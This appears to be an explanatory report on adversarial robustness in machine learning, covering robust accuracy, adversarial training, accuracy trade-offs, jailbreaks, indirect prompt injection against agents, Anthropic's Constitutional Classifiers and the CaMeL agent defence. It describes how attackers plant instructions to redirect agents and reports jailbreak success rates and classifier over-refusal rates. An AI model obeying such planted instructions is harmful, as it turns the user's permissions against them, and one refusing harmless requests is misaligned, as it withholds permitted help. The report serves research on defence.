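# Incentives and Metrics for Adversarial Robustness in AI Development

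## What is adversarial robustness, and how does it differ from accuracy?

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine learning model keeps behaving correctly when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. A model is a program that has learned from examples to turn an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output, such as a label or an answer. Developers usually judge a model by its clean accuracy, which is the share of untampered inputs that it handles correctly. Attackers, however, look for inputs that the model gets wrong rather than sending it a fair sample.

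The study of such attacks and of defences against them is called adversarial machine learning. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, has published a taxonomy and glossary of the field, organised by type of machine learning method, the stage of a system's life when an attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Some attackers corrupt the data from which a model learns, but robustness here concerns attacks on a finished model in use.

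A model can be much less accurate on hostile inputs than on ordinary ones. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits, and it got 99.2% of the ordinary test images right. When a simple attack altered those images, changing each pixel only within a fixed limit, the same network got 6.4% right.

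One explanation for gaps like this is incentives. Developers improve what they can measure and what someone will pay for, but robustness has been measured poorly and few people have paid for it. A rival explanation is that robustness is hard to achieve, so better rewards would not have improved it much.

### An average and a worst case

Take *n* test inputs, x₁ to xₙ, with correct answers y₁ to yₙ. Write *f* for the model, so that f(xᵢ) is its answer to input number *i*. Then:

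clean accuracy = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[ f(xᵢ) = yᵢ ]

The sign Σᵢ means "add up over all *n* inputs". The expression 1[ … ] equals one if the statement in brackets is true and zero if false. The formula therefore gives the number of right answers divided by the number of inputs.

For robust accuracy, the attacker may alter each input before the model receives it. Write Δ for the set of all changes that the attacker may make, and δ for any one of them:

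robust accuracy = (1/n) × Σᵢ min over δ in Δ of 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ ]

Here xᵢ + δ is the altered input, and "min" picks the worst result that any permitted change produces. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines the measure this way, counting an input as correct only if the model answers correctly under every permitted change. Robust accuracy can never be higher than clean accuracy, because the attacker may also leave the input unchanged.

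Testers can estimate a system's average performance from a few hundred or a few thousand inputs, but not its worst case. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing it fail. An attacker searches for the failure, so its rarity offers much less protection than it would against random inputs.

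Nobody can search all of Δ for a model of realistic size. Researchers instead run the best attacks they have and count the inputs the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack could find more errors. Other methods prove a lower bound, but it is often far below the true value. In April 2026 RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues founded, listed a model that kept 75.28% accuracy under the site's standard set of attacks, which would have put it first. A further attack lowered its accuracy to 73.10%, just below the 73.71% of the model that now leads. By contrast, anyone who recomputes a model's clean accuracy on a fixed test set gets the same figure, because it doesn't depend on which attacks have been tried.

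### How the ranking can reverse

Suppose that two models each classify 1,000 images. All the figures in this table are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on ordinary images | 950 (95%) | 900 (90%) |
| Right under attack | 500 (50%) | 700 (70%) |
| Attack success rate, out of images first answered correctly | 450 of 950 (47%) | 200 of 900 (22%) |
| Attack success rate, out of all images | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |

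A buyer would pick model A based on clean accuracy but model B based on robust accuracy. The last two rows show the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks, or of attacked scenarios, in which the attacker gets the intended result. ASR varies with the denominator, so the same test of model B yields 22% or 30%, depending on whether the tester counts images that the model would have got wrong even without an attack.

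Which model is better in use depends partly on how often attackers turn up. If they send a share *p* of the inputs, A gets 950 − 450*p* right per thousand and B gets 900 − 200*p*. A gives more right answers in total when *p* is below 0.2, so a developer who expects few attacks and counts every error alike has good reason to ship A. If errors on attacked inputs cost more than other errors, as they tend to when the attacker is after money, B becomes the better choice at a lower value of *p*.

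The rankings of real models can reverse in the same way. The best-known RobustBench ranking uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The last of its 99 entries is a model with ordinary training, which has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The top entry has slightly lower clean accuracy, 93.68%, but 73.71% robust accuracy. Biggio and Roli (2017) illustrate the reversal in *Wild Patterns* with a graph of two hypothetical classifiers, in which the one that is more accurate without an attack loses its lead as the attack gets stronger. Which of two models is more accurate may therefore depend on the strength of the attack.

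Training accounts for much of this. Ordinary training adjusts the numbers inside a model so as to lower its average error on the training examples, and nothing in that procedure pushes the worst case down. Mądry and colleagues put the attacker inside the training problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The symbol θ stands for the model's internal numbers, S for the permitted changes, and L for the loss, a score that rises as the answer gets worse. E is the average over examples *x* with correct answers *y*. The attacker picks the permitted change that maximizes the loss, and the developer then picks the θ that keeps the average of those losses small. Trained this way, their digit reader got 98.8% right on ordinary images and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR-10, the same method got 87.3% and 45.8%, respectively. Developers can therefore gain some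 robustness against a narrowly defined attacker, but [accuracy on clean images falls](#).

### Threat models and kinds of test

Robust accuracy has no meaning until Δ is specified. Δ is part of the threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge, resources and permitted changes. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without it no experiment could disprove a claim of robustness. In the CIFAR-10 ranking, the attacker may shift each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. Other tasks need different limits. In malware detection, for example, the attacker can change much of a malicious program as long as it still does its damage. The defender there cares about malicious files that pass as harmless, and hardly at all about harmless files flagged as malicious.

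The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the size of the change. In a "white-box" test the attacker knows the model completely, and in a "black-box" test the attacker can at most send inputs and look at the results. Carlini and colleagues advise developers to assume that attackers know how the defence works. Cryptographers have long assumed the same about their own methods, so they rely on keeping the key secret.

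A static benchmark uses the same test inputs whatever the model or its defences. It takes few resources to run and makes models easy to compare, but real attackers adapt to the defences they face. In an adaptive attack, the tester designs or adjusts the attack for the particular defence under test. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, require the tester to build the attack after the developer has fully specified the defence, and to rebuild it if the defence then changes. Red teaming is a broader practice in which authorised people try to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses, whether or not they produce a score.

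### From spam filters to agents

Research on adversarial robustness predates the current generation of AI. Biggio and Roli date the field's first major work to 2004, when researchers showed that a few changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a filter while leaving it readable. Spammers stood to gain because a message that arrives can sell something. In 2005 they began putting their text inside attached images. As the volume grew in 2006 and 2007, defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and software that reads text in images. Spammers then added visual noise, and defenders trained filters on how the images looked instead. This kind of spam later declined, though spammers kept inventing other tricks.

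Researchers turned their attention to deep neural networks from 2014, after Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make these networks misclassify photographs. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples. More than 3,000 papers on the subject had appeared by the time RobustBench was published. The benefit to an attacker was now less obvious. Carlini and colleagues list some real benefits, such as getting a forbidden picture past a content filter or an advertisement past an ad-blocker, but they concede that real attackers may have little financial motive in the often-cited case of altered road signs. A large part of the field was studying attacks with little financial payoff, so companies had little reason to pay for defences.

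Chatbots changed who could attack a model and why. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse, such as help with a crime. The user who writes it needs only a text box, with no access to pixels or code. Agents, which are models that act for a user by reading web pages, handling email or running software, can also be attacked by a third party. In indirect prompt injection, the third party plants instructions in material the agent reads to redirect it. The attacker may then be able to do whatever the agent has permission to do, such as open private files, send messages or spend money. The person harmed is usually the user, who did nothing unusual.

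These attacks are also harder to score. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that adversarial problems for large language models are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the older image problems. The formula for robust accuracy requires a correct answer *y* and a set Δ of changes that leave that answer correct. Both exist for a photograph of a cat, but a general-purpose chatbot has no single task, so often no single correct answer, and there is no natural limit on what a user may type. Testers can still report an attack success rate, but it depends on what they count as success and how many attempts they allow the attacker.

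### The model and the system around it

Companies deploy models inside products, where other software feeds the model inputs and acts on its outputs, and the model's robustness can differ widely from the product's security. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks on deployed systems with millions of users, carried out by a team of researchers with full access to the internals. The weaknesses often lay in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, the models after it processed material they were not built to handle. Making each model more accurate would not have fixed these errors.

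The surrounding system can also protect a weak model. Even with full knowledge of the software and the models, the team seldom succeeded at the first attempt. A system that stopped responding after several suspicious inputs would therefore have made the attack harder, without any change to the model. Evtimov and colleagues also found that guarding a model from outside was more practical than retraining it, because other software depended on the pattern of the model's outputs and engineers could update a separate guard faster. Protections around a model are called safeguards, and a common one is a classifier that screens inputs or outputs. Many safeguards are also models, so attackers can try to fool them too.

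The paper describes one company's experience, gives no counts of attacks or failures, and predates today's chatbots. It still shows that a buyer cannot judge a product's security from the robust accuracy of its model. The attackers the team considered most likely could rarely make tiny changes to pixels and had no reason to limit themselves to such changes, so high robust accuracy against tiny pixel changes would have been little evidence of how much danger those products faced.

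### What the incentive explanation has to show

The complaint about measurement is already well supported for image models. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that other researchers had quickly shown that most papers proposing defences were wrong. A developer who wanted to reward real progress could not easily have distinguished it from a good result on a weak test.

There is less evidence about payment. *Ares* (2022), a paper on a simulation tool for attackers and defenders, cites a survey in which most organisations knew of adversarial examples but lacked the tools to study them, and found the threat "futuristic". This evidence is second-hand and predates the wide use of chatbots. In a small comparison from speech technology, Evtimov and colleagues report that the standard dataset for detecting fake recordings held 18,000 utterances, while a dataset for the recognition task itself held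 over 65,000.

A company willing to give up some accuracy for robustness may not know how much it would lose. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, points out that papers on robust models rarely report how an ordinary model does on the same task. If a robust model has 84% clean accuracy, the buyer cannot tell whether robustness has lowered accuracy by two points or ten. Bunzel compares a two-point loss to an insurance premium that may be acceptable, while a ten-point loss may make the model unusable.

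Adversarial robustness may remain unsolved because it is technically hard, rather than because incentives are weak. Publication gave researchers some incentive to work on the problem, but thousands of papers did not solve it even for small photographs. Spam filtering, an older test case, partly supports both explanations. Defenders had strong reasons to act and countered image spam within a couple of years, but spammers, who were also being paid, found other methods.

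## What does robustness cost in accuracy, helpfulness and computing?

Making a model robust can lengthen training, cause more mistakes on ordinary inputs, require extra computing for every answer and lead the model to refuse harmless requests. If these drawbacks are large and unavoidable, a developer who neglects robustness may be making a sensible choice, and better rewards would change little. If they are small, or shrink once somebody works on them, it is more plausible that poor incentives explain the neglect.

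### Adversarial training

The method by which Mądry and colleagues made their image models robust is called adversarial training. Ordinary training works through the examples in small batches and adjusts the model slightly after each one. Adversarial training puts a search for damaging changes before each adjustment:

1. The computer takes a batch of images with their correct labels and alters each one at random within the permitted limit.
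2. It changes each image a little further in a direction that raises the loss, without leaving the limit, and repeats this a fixed number of times.
3. It adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the loss on the altered images.
4. It moves on to the next batch. When an image comes up again, the search starts afresh, because the model has changed in the meantime.

Most of the extra computing goes into the search. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues used seven search steps per image. Each step runs the image through the network and traces the loss back to the pixels, which takes about as much computing as an ordinary training adjustment. Seven search steps and one adjustment therefore take about eight times the computing of ordinary training.

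Mądry and colleagues also tried a one-step attack, which needs less computing. When larger changes to the images were allowed, networks trained on this attack learned to handle the narrow range of altered images it produces but had no robustness against the stronger, multi-step attack. Very small networks trained on the multi-step attack ended up giving the same answer for every image, although they could learn the task through ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues therefore needed larger networks, which take more computing to run as well as to train.

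Even so, the CIFAR-10 model's clean accuracy of 87.3% was about eight points below the 95.2% that the same network reached after ordinary training.

### Data on which accuracy and robustness conflict

Better training might recover those eight points, or the task itself might force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when training examples were scarce, most clearly for handwritten digits, because the altered images acted as extra examples. As they added data, the gain shrank and then became a loss. They also constructed artificial data for which they proved that no training method avoids the trade-off.

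Each example in their data has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a list of measurements called features. One feature is a strong clue, which equals *y* with probability *p* and −*y* otherwise. The other *d* features are weak clues, each a random number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, centred at +η when the label is +1 and at −η when it is −1, where η is small.

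The average of many weak clues is very reliable, even though each clue alone is almost useless. With 10,000 weak clues and an η of 0.03, averaging shrinks the standard deviation to 0.01. The centre then lies three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average gives the right label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can move the centre from +0.03 to −0.03, and a classifier that depends on the average is then right less than 1% of the time. The same attacker can't flip the strong clue, which would have to move from +1 to below zero.

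The theorem covers every possible classifier for these data:

if clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then robust accuracy is at most δp / (1 − p)

Here δ is the error rate on clean examples, not a change to an input as in the earlier formulas. To see why the bound holds, suppose *p* = 0.95. In 95% of attacked examples, the strong clue is right but the attack has made the weak clues point to the wrong label. Each of these looks identical to a clean example of the opposite class whose strong clue is wrong, as it is in 5% of clean examples. The classifier can't distinguish the two, and the same answer can't be right for both. The attacked examples are 19 times as common as the clean ones they resemble, so each percentage point of clean error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

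| Clean accuracy is at least | Robust accuracy is at most |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

A classifier reaches the last row by ignoring the weak clues and using only the strong one. More data or computing would not raise any of these limits. Giving up four points of clean accuracy, from 99% to 95%, raises the limit on robust accuracy by 76 points, but anyone who compares models only by clean accuracy would still choose the 99% model.

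*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attacker in this construction does not produce proper adversarial examples, at least under its own definition. Suppose an example's strong clue was wrong to begin with. Once the attacker has reversed the weak clues too, all the clues point to the other class, and it is debatable whether a classifier that chooses that class has made a mistake. The theorem counts this as an error because the change stayed within the numerical limit.

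Real data may not closely resemble the construction either, though Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in simple classifiers of handwritten digits. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels with little connection to the label, while the robust one gave no weight to pixels whose connection fell below a certain threshold. This supports their account of how models lose accuracy when they become robust, but it doesn't prove that the loss is unavoidable for photographs.

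### Setting the balance

A developer who accepts that there is some trade-off still has to decide how much accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made this an explicit setting in a training method called TRADES. They start by splitting the error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

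Natural error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right without an attack, but that a permitted change can push across the nearby boundary between two answers. In the invented comparison above, model A has a natural error of 5% and a boundary error of 45%, while model B has 10% and 20%.

For a task with two possible answers, TRADES then looks for the model *f* that achieves

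min over f of E[ φ( f(x)·y ) + max over x′ of φ( f(x)·f(x′) / λ ) ]

The label *y* is again +1 or −1, f(x) is a score whose sign gives the model's answer, and x′ is any permitted alteration of *x*. The loss φ shrinks as the number inside it grows. The term with *y* penalises wrong answers on ordinary inputs. The term with x′ penalises the model if some permitted change would alter its answer, whether or not that answer was right. The developer sets λ, and larger values favour accuracy over robustness.

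Zhang and colleagues illustrate the extremes with a toy example in which the inputs lie along a line and the correct label alternates between strips no wider than the attacker's reach. A classifier that learns the strips perfectly has a natural error of 0% and a robust error of 100%, since the attacker can always move an input into a neighbouring strip. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the inputs, with or without an attack. That is the lowest robust error possible here, but the classifier is useless, which is a reason never to judge a model by robustness alone.

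On real images, TRADES reached a robust accuracy of about 57% in a setting where earlier defences reached at most about 47%. It also won a 2018 public contest that received about 2,000 submissions. A better method can therefore raise robustness even if each method still involves a trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

### How far apart real images are

The strips in that toy example have no gap between classes, but photographs of cats and lorries differ a great deal. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the gap between classes in four image datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from zero to one. The usual attack on CIFAR-10 may change each value by up to 0.031, and the closest two training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, almost seven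 times as far. In a set of photographed house numbers, the ratio was about three after they removed three faulty examples out of 73,257.

From this they prove that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. If every image lies at least 2r from every image of another class, and the attacker can move an image by less than r, then the altered image is less than r from its own class and more than r from all the others, so a classifier that picks the nearest class will always be right.

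This shows that such a classifier exists, but not how to train one. The classifier would have to compute the distance from a new image to every possible member of each class, and developers have only a sample of those members. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured collected images rather than all images that could occur. Their result doesn't contradict the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, which concerns artificial classes that overlap, but it does show that the theorem is a poor guide to these particular photographs.

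Yang and colleagues instead blame current training methods. The most robust models also did much better on training images than on new ones. Adding dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, improved both clean and robust accuracy on two datasets. They point out that researchers had invented new loss functions for robustness but still tailored network designs and the rest of the training process to accuracy. If they are right, part of the measured loss of accuracy arises because researchers spent years working on accuracy rather than robustness, as the incentive explanation would predict.

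Later results on CIFAR-10 fit this view. *Initial Query*, a test question for language models on the researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, contains a copy of the RobustBench ranking from about 2024. That ranking falls between the first results and the current leader.

| CIFAR-10 model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| RobustBench leader, about 2024 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
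| RobustBench leader, 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

In 2017 the robust model was 7.9 points less accurate on clean images than the same network with ordinary training. The current leader on RobustBench is only 1.1 points behind the ordinary model listed there, which has 94.78% accuracy. But this comparison favors the leader because the two models didn't have the same resources. The leader of about 2024 trained on 50 million extra synthetic images, a thousand times as many as the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10. An ordinary model with comparable data and computing might well exceed 94.78%. Developers have recovered much of the lost accuracy partly by using more data and computing in training, and an attacker can still defeat the best model on about a quarter of the images.

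### Refusals and computing in chatbots

For chatbots, the usual counterpart of lost accuracy is over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests. A chatbot that refused everything would be immune to jailbreaks but useless. Developers can also add safeguards without retraining the chatbot, but these require extra computing each time it is used.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published figures for both costs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes safeguards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained two classifiers on them. One checks the user's message before the chatbot answers, and the other checks the answer as the chatbot writes it and can stop it midway.

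The prototype withstood a long public bounty programme, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. The team then expanded the list of permitted content, used a smaller model for the classifiers and adjusted their thresholds for blocking a conversation. The team tested the later version, which covered only chemical weapons, against automated jailbreak attempts.

With the classifiers, fewer than 5% of the attempts succeeded, compared with 86% without them. The refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computing needed to run the chatbot rose by 23.7%.

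A rise of 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 conversations is only 19 more refusals, so the estimate is rough. It also averages over all users, and the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. Wider coverage seems to cause more wrongful refusals. The improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic when the team applied it to the prototype's broader list of forbidden content. On a service with a million conversations a day, 44% would mean 440,000 refusals, 1.74% would mean 17,400, and 0.38% would mean 3,800.

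*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Anthropic reduced these drawbacks. The team first built a single "exchange" classifier that read each answer together with the question, because some attacks had produced answers that looked innocent on their own. This took 50% more computing than the previous system. They then put a small classifier that needed little computing in front, which passed only about 10% of traffic to the exchange classifier. In the final version, a very simple classifier called a linear probe does the first check. It needs almost no extra computing because it reuses calculations the chatbot has already made while writing its answer, and it sends about 5.5% of traffic onwards.

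| System | Computing, relative to the previous system | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

A serious weakness here is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Replacing the previous system with the exchange classifier halved the rate of serious weaknesses and nearly halved refusals, so robustness and helpfulness both improved. The last step, from the two-stage system to the final one, reduced the number of weaknesses found from five to one but increased refusals. Counts this small are thin evidence of greater robustness, and the testers' tasks and rewards also changed between some of the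 trials.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports roughly 1% added computing and a refusal rate of 0.05%, which it describes as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The two rates come from different tests. The 0.38% was an increase in refusals under a list limited to chemical weapons, while the 0.05% is the share of all traffic that a broader system flagged. Compared with the previous system's rate in the table, 0.073%, the drop is about a third. The drop in computing is much larger and easier to believe, because most traffic no longer reaches a classifier that needs a lot of computing.

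Even with better classifiers, developers still face the choice that λ represents in TRADES. For any given classifier, they must pick a score above which it blocks a conversation, and a lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues first set limits on wrongful refusals, then chose the threshold that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. Improving the classifier let them catch more jailbreaks within the same limits.

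### Tasks that a protected agent cannot finish

The problem is harder for agents, because they have to read material from strangers to be useful. CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), limits what that material can do. A language model that is given only the user's request writes a short program for the task. Emails, web pages and other untrusted material may supply data to the program but cannot change its steps. The system also tracks where each piece of data came from and who may receive it, and checks both against a set of rules before the agent acts.

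Aktagon's *CaMeL* (2026), a summary of the work, gives the example of an agent setting up a meeting. If a planted instruction replaces a participant's address with the attacker's, the rules block the invitation because the attacker has no right to see the event's details. The agent can still invite other people.

The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while reading material that may contain planted instructions. According to Aktagon, agents completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without any defence. For one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, successful attacks fell from 300 to none. A March 2025 abstract of the CaMeL paper gives 67% rather than 77%, so the loss depends on the version of the work as well as the design. Visual Summary's *CaMeL*, another secondary account, reports that the system processed 2.82 times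 as much text as an undefended agent. At that ratio, the extra computing may be a bigger drawback than the lost tasks.

CaMeL also needs more detailed descriptions of the tools. An ordinary agent can work out how to read a search result after seeing it, but a CaMeL program must specify how to read the result before the search runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to groups of agents, reports that the standard tool descriptions in AgentDojo and a second benchmark didn't contain enough information. The researchers had to add a full description of what each tool returns to get reasonable results. They regard this as a modest task that a developer does once for each set of tools, rather than as a limit of the approach.

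Better documentation won't help with every task. If a user asks an agent to open a colleague's email and do whatever it says, the agent can help only by letting untrusted text decide its next steps, which CaMeL prevents. The weak clues in Tsipras and colleagues' data pose the same problem, because the attacker can change the same information that helps the classifier. Some loss of usefulness is inherent when useful information and attacks arrive by the same route. The size of that loss depends on how often users want such tasks, so we can't infer it for a particular product from a benchmark score of 77%.

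### Where the costs show up

These defences have different drawbacks, only some of which affect the figures that developers advertise. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, the usual headline figure for an image classifier. CaMeL lowers the share of tasks completed, which buyers use to compare agents. A separate classifier leaves the chatbot itself unchanged, so the chatbot's scores in mathematics or programming stay the same unless the classifier blocks some of the test questions. It does increase the developer's computing bill and lead to refusals for a small number of users. A developer who cares about published scores therefore has a reason to prefer a separate classifier to retraining, even if retraining would give the same protection.

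The refusals and computing that robustness adds have also fallen quickly. Cunningham and colleagues write that the levels reported in 2025 had limited the prospects for deploying the first system, and within about a year the team had a version that used a small fraction of the computing. This is one company's account of its own product, and it covers a narrow class of forbidden requests. It still counts against the view that robustness always requires too many refusals or too much computing, because the developer reduced both once it had a practical reason to.

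## Does robustness improve on its own as models become more capable?

Some measures of robustness improve as models become more capable and others don't, depending on the attack and on how the developer trained the model. Developers already have strong reasons to make models more capable, meaning better at general tasks such as answering questions, solving mathematics problems and writing code. They would need no separate reward for robustness if it always improved with capability.

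### Comparing safety tests with a capability score

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether common safety benchmarks measure anything other than capability. The title is their word for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. They tested 26 chat models in four steps:

1. They collected each model's scores on 12 benchmarks of language, knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled them so that every benchmark had an average of zero and the same spread.
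2. They applied principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores on which the models differ most. That sum is a model's capability score.
3. They scored the same models on each safety benchmark, with higher numbers always meaning a safer model.
4. They calculated how closely the ranking by capability matched the ranking by safety.

If zᵢⱼ is the rescaled score of model *i* on benchmark *j*, and wⱼ is the weight of that benchmark, then:

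capability score of model i = Σⱼ wⱼ zᵢⱼ

This single score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others.

The last step uses Spearman's rank correlation. When no two models tie, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / ( n(n² − 1) )

where *n* is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 in safety. Four of the differences are one place, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100% and reversed rankings give −100%. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

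| Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ANLI: language questions that people wrote to fool older models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE: language tasks with altered wording | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++: the same idea with stronger attacks | 45.8% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Jailbreaks that an algorithm optimised | −28.4% |
| Jailbreaks written by another language model | −42.8% |
| ImageNet-A: unaltered photographs that mislead classifiers | 97.9% |
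| Photographs with small, deliberate pixel changes | −41.8% |

The older adversarial language tests now largely measure capability. Their attacks target models that are long out of date, and newer models handle the altered questions about as well as ordinary ones. The original, unaltered tasks behind AdvGLUE had a capability correlation of 61.7%, almost the same as AdvGLUE itself. A developer could therefore report progress on "adversarial" benchmarks like these just by training a larger model.

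On the jailbreak tests, more capable models tended to be slightly less safe. The evidence for a decline is weak, because with 26 models a rank correlation must reach about 39% in either direction to pass the usual test of statistical significance, and only the correlation for jailbreaks written by another model does. Some less capable models may also have looked safe because they couldn't follow a complicated attack or give a useful answer to it. Still, these figures show no sign that capability protected models against jailbreaks.

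For images, Ren and colleagues used ordinary accuracy as the capability score and compared 63 adversarially trained models. The more accurate ones tended to be less robust to pixel changes, which fits the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues described.

### Thirteen models under prompt injection

The models in that comparison date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since done more safety training. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 newer models using attacks from a public competition. It found a correlation of −0.31 (p = 0.3) between each model's ASR, calculated over all attempts, and its score on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Because a higher ASR means a less robust model, a negative correlation here means that more capable models tended to be more robust, whereas in the table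 above it means they tended to be less robust.

The p-value means that if capability and ASR were unrelated, samples of 13 models would still show a correlation at least this strong about 30% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74, a strong benefit from capability, to +0.29, a mild harm. A sample of 13 can reliably detect only very strong correlations. If the true correlation were −0.31, researchers would need about 80 models for an 80% chance of detecting it. The effective sample is also smaller than 13, because three of the models are Claude models and others also share a developer. The result therefore doesn't establish whether capability improves robustness.

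Two models can be about equally good at science questions and still differ a good deal in robustness. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, but attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Part of this gap comes from a difference in the tests. Kimi can't process images, so it wasn't tested on the scenarios in which an agent operates a computer screen, where attacks on Gemini succeeded 16.2% of the time. But when the researchers replayed a collection of successful attacks on every model, 45% worked on Gemini and 30% on Kimi.

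Within the Claude family, more capable models were more robust: the attack success rate was 0.5% for Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. But three models would fall into this order by chance one time in six. Amazon's two Nova models show the same pattern. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. If so, robustness depends largely on the developer's choices, though a developer's safety training may work better on its more capable models.

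### Larger models

Comparisons between companies' products mix the effects of capability with those of safety training. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) separated these effects by using Pythia, a family of models that share a design and training data but differ in size. They trained versions with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to sort text into two classes. They then attacked the models by adding optimised text to each input, and measured success only on inputs that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

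The effect of model size varied by task. When the models judged whether film reviews were positive, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, the attack success rate was higher for a model with 6.7 billion parameters than for one with 124 million. When the models judged which of two words was longer, size made no difference.

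Larger size improved robustness more reliably in models that had some safety training. Among the chat versions of Qwen2.5, which Alibaba had trained to refuse harmful requests, each larger model was more robust than the one before. Howe and colleagues also gave their classifiers adversarial training, and on several tasks five rounds cut the ASR from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models still had to be trained for robustness. They needed fewer examples to reach a given level, but each example took so much more computing that the total rose.

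After training against text added at the end of an input, larger models could withstand most attacks that placed the text slightly earlier, while smaller models did worse. But no model could reliably withstand an attack that placed the text at the beginning.

### Longer reasoning

Many recent models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers pay for this extra computing because it improves results in mathematics and programming, so any robustness it brings is a side benefit. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) measured that benefit in two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which had no adversarial training for the tasks.

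In one experiment, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker could write almost anything. The attacker won if the model gave a particular wrong answer. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The researchers found much the same when they planted instructions in web pages. In some tests the success rate rose before it fell, apparently because a model with very little reasoning couldn't follow the attacker's instructions either.

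Human attackers were harder to stop. More reasoning roughly halved their success rate, which is useful but still leaves it far from zero. Forty testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, and the three levels in between differed little. When the researchers replayed successful attacks from other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

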